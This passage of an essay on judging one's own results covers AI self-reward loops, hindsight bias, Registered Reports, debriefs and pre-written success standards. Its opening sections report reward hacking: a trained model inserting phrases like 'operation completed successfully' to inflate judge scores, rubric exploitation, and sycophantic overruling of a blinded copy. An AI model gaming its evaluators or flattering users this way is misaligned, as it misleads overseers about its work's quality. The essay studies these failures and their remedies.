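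Training can also teach a model to praise its own output, even when the task calls for no opinions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model trained to predict what a computer system would return after an agent's action, such as the text a terminal would display. A language model judge scored most of the predictions. The trained model began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

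The developers responded by basing a tenth of the reward on checks by a program, telling the judge to require an exact match wherever the right output was fixed, and removing everything except the prediction before judging. They don't say that the judge was the model being trained, so the case is evidence about judges in general more than about self-assessment. They also don't report how often the praise appeared or how much each countermeasure helped.

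Creative writing has no single correct answer to check against. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on a judge's scores against a fixed list of criteria. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not keep improving. In one comparison, their win rate against the untrained model's stories levelled off at about 55 to 65 per cent. The writing also became more repetitive, and some stories contained stray words in other languages.

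When training targeted one criterion at a time, such as character development, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 updates and then declined. The judge may have scored the criterion correctly throughout. The mistake was to treat a high score on one aspect of a story as success for the whole story.

### When judging is easier than producing

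The best argument for self-critique loops is that recognizing good work can be easier than producing it. Finding a formula that turns several given numbers into a target number may take many attempts, but anyone can check a proposed formula by calculating the result. A model that judges work better than it writes could therefore use its own verdicts to improve.

Motwani and colleagues had models write several drafts of a story and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen drafts higher on average than single drafts. The advantage grew with the number of drafts and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. The models' weights did not change, so the gain came from selection alone.

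They then used such comparisons for training. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compared stories in pairs instead of scoring them. Every 100 updates, the researchers added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight, so that the model could not keep exploiting the same one. Three professional annotators made 500 comparisons each and preferred the trained model's stories over those of the original model 70.5 per cent of the time.

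The model improved without outside verdicts during training, though people chose the criteria and the schedule. Not every measure showed this improvement. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59 per cent of direct comparisons but scored them slightly lower than the original model's when it used a rubric.

Motwani and colleagues also derive a condition for improvement. For a model that writes two drafts and keeps the one its judge prefers, the average gain in quality is

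(average difference in quality between two drafts) × (judge's success rate − 1/2)

The success rate gives more weight to pairs with larger differences in quality. Suppose half of a model's drafts have a quality of 0.4 and half have a quality of 0.6. Two random drafts differ by 0.2 half the time, so the average difference is 0.1. If the judge picks the better draft 80 per cent of the time, the average quality rises by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If it picks the better one 40 per cent of the time, the average quality falls by 0.01. If all drafts have the same quality, the judge's choice can't improve it.

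They prove that a small, idealized training update improves the model in proportion to the same quantity. A loop therefore improves a model only while the model's answers vary in quality and the judge tends to prefer the better ones. Both conditions can hold at the start and fail later. The stock phrases in the word problems spoiled the judge's preferences, and majority voting eventually removes the variation. An average gain can also hide failures. In the example with 100 problems, the vote helps overall but favours a wrong answer on 40.

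Self-checking worked well on a task where checking is easy. He and colleagues trained models to build formulas from given numbers and to verify their own results. At around update 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model started to exploit its own checking, but they recovered and accuracy kept rising. A version that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60 to more than 80 per cent. An earlier version improved with one wording of the checking instruction but not with another, so wording can matter even when checking is easy.

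Feedback from a judge can sometimes work better than rewards for correct answers. Rentschler and Roberts trained models on problems with the true answer attached, then tested them on problems with random answers attached. Models rewarded for correct answers learned to argue for whatever answer they were given. A model trained with a judge that assessed whether its reasoning led logically to the answer solved over 80 per cent of the test problems despite the misleading answers.

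These successes do not show that judging is easier in general. Liu and colleagues find that models that reason better also tend to judge reasoning better, especially in mathematics and programming. A model may therefore judge worst on the problems where it most needs correction, as the earlier experiments on shared blind spots also suggest.

### How far the comparison with people holds

A self-rewarded model can give itself higher marks as its work gets worse, as a self-serving manager might. Training can produce this pattern through selection by reward, without any wish to look good. The wording of answers varies by chance, the judge happens to score some wording higher, and the update makes that wording more common.

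In the experiments on word problems, accuracy also peaked and then declined when the judge was one of two models from other developers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge instead of the current one made little difference. These results show that a loop can fail even without a model's preference for its own work, though that preference may make the loop worse.

The failures also have different explanations. With majority voting, the feedback's only information about the truth comes from the model's own habits, so it cannot show that a popular answer is wrong. Rabin and Schrag's learner, by contrast, keeps receiving signals from the world and can recover if it misreads few enough of them. The judge of the word problems had told right from wrong well enough to bring accuracy above 90 per cent. It later misread solutions whose errors a competent reader could find, although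 training had selected the solutions it was most likely to misread. The reward is enough to explain the stock phrases, even though they resemble an attempt to deceive.

A closer human parallel is what Levitt and March call superstitious learning, in which an organization with easy targets reinforces whatever it happens to be doing. Selection can also act on people. If a firm promotes the managers whose reports sound most successful without checking those reports, optimists will come to run it, even if they are all sincere.

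## Trials of remedies

A firm that promotes managers for optimistic reports could instead compare each report with a forecast the manager wrote beforehand, which would preserve a record of what she expected. Other remedies define success in advance or change who examines the result. Researchers have tested many of these remedies, but often only by looking at how people judge a single result, without tracking what they decide next.

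### Remembering what was expected

Trying harder does not seem to reduce hindsight bias. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014), a master's thesis that reviews the experiments, reports that cash rewards, warnings, group discussion and telling people they would have to answer for their judgements had no effect. A LessWrong post on hindsight bias describes an experiment about a city that had taken no precautions against a flood. The instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. Of the participants who didn't know whether a flood had happened, 24 per cent thought precautions were necessary. Of those who knew that it had, 57 per cent found the city negligent, or 56 per cent when explicitly warned about hindsight bias.

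Practice does not help much either. Gordon cites two experiments in which people tried to recall their earlier estimates, saw what they had actually estimated, and then repeated the task with new questions. They were as biased as before. A written forecast therefore corrects the memory of one estimate but probably doesn't reduce bias in recalling others, so a learner needs to write a new forecast for each decision.

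Silverstein's laboratory study is the closest test of whether committing to an answer helps people learn. Answering before seeing the solution improved students' knowledge of their own ability but not their test scores.

People can also list reasons why events might have turned out differently. Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1977 with descriptions of scientific experiments. In one, which *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reuses, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical and it becomes either stronger or weaker. People who had learned the result found it more predictable than people who had not, but the difference was smaller if they had to consider how the research could have turned out otherwise. Another entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records a repeat of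 their first experiment with 608 people, which confirmed the bias with an effect of 0.40 standard deviations but did not test the remedy.

In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues tried the remedy on 194 neuropsychologists, who assess how brain disorders affect behaviour. They gave each one a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then said what probability they would have given it. Fewer of them showed the bias if they first wrote one reason why each diagnosis might be right, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

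Gordon reports that people have to write the alternatives down, because just asking them to consider alternatives did not work. Gordon also reports that the exercise did not help a group of professional judges. Long lists can increase the bias because people find them hard to complete, so Roese and Vohs recommend listing no more than two or three alternatives.

A smaller bias does not always mean that people remember their uncertainty better. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) notes that considering the opposite may simply draw people towards a middling answer. Suppose there are two possible outcomes and the exercise moves every estimate halfway to 50 per cent:

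| Estimate for the actual outcome | Outcome that had seemed likely | Outcome that had seemed unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Without knowing the outcome | 60% | 20% |
| Knowing the outcome | 80% | 40% |
| Knowing it, after listing alternatives | 65% | 45% |

The bias falls from 20 points to 5 in the first case but rises to 25 in the second. Experimenters could therefore test this explanation by using outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

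Improving decisions is harder than reducing biases. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018) found that listing alternative diagnoses did not make students' diagnoses more accurate. The students were working on undiagnosed cases, so this result does not contradict the trial with neuropsychologists, but it is a reason not to assume that the exercise improves future work.

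### Deciding beforehand what counts as success

Scientists have made the largest attempt to define success in advance. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews a study's question and methods and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the Registered Reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

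Better interpretation is only one possible cause of this gap. Ordinary journals may reject negative results, and authors may not submit them. Authors may also keep trying analyses until one gives a positive result. Researchers may choose the new format for hypotheses they already doubt, such as when they want to repeat a disputed finding. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both explain part of the gap.

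Selective publication could produce the whole gap by itself. Suppose 44 per cent of all studies have positive results, and journals publish every positive result but only a share r of the negative ones. The published share of positive results is then

0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56r)

This equals 0.96 if r is about 0.03, which means journals publish about one negative result in 30. If authors also misread a third of their negative results as positive, publishing about one in 14 of the rest would produce the same gap. So the two percentages cannot show how much misreading there was.

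Registering a plan seems to help less when journals do not promise to publish the results. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64 per cent of psychology papers with a registered plan, some of them Registered Reports, and in 79 per cent of other papers. This gap is much smaller than the one for Registered Reports, although the samples differ. Muller and colleagues found spin in a quarter of the trial abstracts they examined, even though researchers had preregistered nearly all the trials. Registered Reports give readers more failures to learn from, but the comparison does not show whether the scientists who ran the studies changed their minds.

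There is less evidence on remedies for managers. In Vereckey's (2024) Tuck School profile, Audia advises leaders to set specific expectations before work begins, and boards to do the same for chief executives. This advice draws on his studies of the bias, not on a trial of the remedy. Ranking goals may not be enough, since many students in his radio station experiment knew the order and still gave the secondary measure more importance. An organization may also have to state what it will do if the main measure is bad and the secondary one is good.

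Accountability could discourage people from changing the standard, but it may affect what they report more than what they believe. Audia found that closely watched firms used fewer custom-made comparison groups, but their executives could still have made flattering comparisons in private. Researchers would learn more from a trial that required some units to defend their results to an outsider and then tracked their later decisions.

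### Examining results together

Structured debriefs have the best evidence of improving later performance. In a debrief, people review a specific event to learn from it, usually with a guide and without assigning blame. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations. An improvement of that size puts the average person who had a debrief ahead of about 75 per cent of those who had none. A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

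These averages do not show that debriefs correct misread failures. People may improve because they get extra practice, hear useful advice or learn to coordinate. Many debriefs also follow training exercises, in which the instructor knows what a good performance looks like. A company reviewing a campaign with rising sales and falling profits may have nobody with that knowledge.

Even a guide who knows the outcome can mislead the group. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* (2024) warns that instructors in training simulations are particularly vulnerable to hindsight bias because they run the same scenario repeatedly. They may oversimplify the causes of the outcome and leave the learners' reasons unexplored. Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988), who studied 160 doctors and trainees at hospital conferences where an audience works through a difficult case, were similarly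 concerned that hindsight bias makes people who already know the diagnosis learn less from the case.

When an outcome is unclear, each person should write down a verdict before discussing it. If five people judge independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of recognizing a failure, a majority will recognize it 84 per cent of the time. If the most senior person speaks first and everyone agrees, the chance stays at 70 per cent. But if all five ran the project and each has only a 40 per cent chance of recognizing its failure, a majority will do so just 32 per cent of the time. A group of people with the same bias can judge worse than one of them alone, so the group needs members who had no part in the work.

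### Giving a model a blinded copy of itself

Unlike a person, a language model can consult a version of itself that never learned the outcome, by putting the question to a copy of itself in a new conversation. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with two older models. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people of varying race and gender in 65 situations, such as whether to approve a loan. For comparison, the models also made each decision without being given race or gender.

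The table gives the average distance, in log odds, from the answer without race or gender. A distance of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by 47, which turns an even chance of "yes" into about 98 or 2 per cent.

| What the model saw or was told | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
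| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced average favouritism towards particular groups, but moved individual decisions further from those the models made without the information. Like Fischhoff's students, the models could not reproduce the answers they would have given with less information.

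Christian and Mazor then gave the models the answers of a copy that had seen only the version without race and gender. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. This brought their decisions closer to the blinded ones than any instruction had, and left no significant bias for or against a group. When told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they did not know them, the models chose to consult a copy in only 8 to 35 per cent of cases, and Qwen sometimes passed on the information it should have removed.

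The method worked less completely on 60 disputes between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 followed its blinded copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76 per cent when it did not. Christian and Mazor infer that the models sometimes favoured the user knowingly. However, the results do not establish why the model overruled the copy. A model might treat the copy's answer as one more opinion and find it more convincing when it agrees with the user.

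Neither task required a model to grade its own work. The closest evidence is that GPT-5 could judge its software patches almost perfectly in a new conversation. A copy of the model in a new conversation should help where the earlier one has biased the original, but it has the same gaps in ability and no more information about the outcome. Getting that information would require a check that the agent cannot access, true answers mixed into its training, or a second party who can inspect the result.

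### Asking a model for several estimates

Asking one model for several estimates takes fewer resources but is unreliable. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for either one number or five weighted estimates, which a program averaged. Of 45 preregistered tests across five model configurations, 11 found a reliable effect in a predicted or otherwise specified direction, and some of those tests did not compare the two formats. Only one effect, a harmful one, was clearly larger than the minimum size Jhang had set as important.

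That effect appeared when Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. The correct answer was 100 per cent. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its average error by about 10 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by about 4. A model that would answer correctly if asked for one estimate may add lower ones to fill a list of five. Follow-up experiments with other probability problems partly support this explanation. Asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error by 2.75 points. The request itself caused most of this increase, since using the weights to average the same five numbers hardly changed the error.

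Jhang also adapted Fischhoff's design to 90 everyday situations. Models estimated how likely an outcome was, and in separate conversations were told that it had occurred and tried to disregard this. Four of the configurations gave slightly lower estimates when told the outcome, the reverse of hindsight bias, perhaps because they overcorrected. The models may also have seen the situations in training, since they came from a public dataset. With two of the configurations, asking for five estimates raised the answers, but that is an improvement only if it brings them closer to the estimates made without the outcome.

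Both studies measured judgements within a conversation, with the models' weights fixed. Neither tested whether better judgements led to better work afterwards.

### A pilot programme with a written standard

Suppose a school district wants to try a new drug education course. It surveys 2,000 pupils in schools that teach the course and 2,000 in similar schools that do not. About 20 per cent of pupils would normally report using drugs in the past month. Before the course starts, the district writes this record:

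| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Drug use will be 4 percentage points lower in the schools with the course |
| Main measure | Reported use in the past month, from an anonymous survey |
| Threshold | Success at 3 points or more, failure below 0.5, and another year of testing in between |
| Date | Two years after the course ends, because D.A.R.E.'s early gains faded within that time |
| Judge | An outside researcher who does not know which schools taught the course |
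| Valid excuse | Schools taught fewer than 80 per cent of the lessons |

The district chose 3 points as the smallest reduction worth the cost. If pupils' answers are independent, the survey has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a result below 0.5 makes a true reduction of 3 points unlikely. Pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another, so a real survey would need a wider margin or more schools. Under the simple assumption, the rule works as follows:

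| True effect of the course | Verdict of success | More testing | Verdict of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 1% | 34% | 65% |
| Reduction of 4 points | 79% | 21% | Less than 1% |

Two years later, drug use is 0.2 points lower in the schools with the course. Pupils there like the police much more, and teachers praise the lessons. Without a record, an official could remember expecting only a small effect, or say that good relations with the police had always been the purpose. The record shows that the forecast was wrong by 3.8 points and that the course failed on its main measure. If the schools taught 95 per cent of the lessons, the official cannot blame poor delivery either.

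The district can still use the good survey results. It can decide that better relations with the police are worth paying for, but it should treat this as a new goal, set a threshold for it and compare the course with cheaper ways of achieving it. It can also investigate why drug use hardly changed. One possible reason is that pupils in the comparison schools had other drug education, as in Sloboda's trial of the revised D.A.R.E. curriculum.

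### The costs of a fixed standard

A written standard can hold people to the wrong measure. The district's survey would count a course as successful if pupils used less cannabis but drank more alcohol instead. In the sign-up page experiment, removing email verification counted as progress because the formula ignored account quality. Recording possible harms alongside the main measure gives the judge a reason to stop a course that passes on that measure alone, though it also gives people more figures to argue over.

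Managers who set their own threshold can also make it too easy. A forecast of a 1-point reduction is hard to miss by much, and a district that rewarded staff for meeting forecasts would encourage such caution. Someone who does not benefit from a favourable verdict should therefore approve the threshold. Vereckey reports that some executives avoid precise expectations because they think these take away people's autonomy. Audia disagrees, but exploratory work may need more freedom. A team that does not yet know what its project could achieve might do better to write down what it hopes to find out, and wait until the next trial to set a threshold for success.

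People are more likely to corrupt a fixed measure when the stakes are high. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues found that surgery then shifted towards healthier patients, and that results for sicker heart attack patients got worse. The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors and hospitals can see risks that an adjustment misses. A school could likewise lower its reported drug use by making pupils doubt that the survey was anonymous.

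The district should be able to correct a bad standard, but not to rewrite it whenever the results are disappointing. It can date each change, give the reason and, where possible, make the change before anyone sees the results. If it finds the problem after that, it can report the verdict under both standards, as Park and Choi did when they found that their registered measure left out harmful changes.
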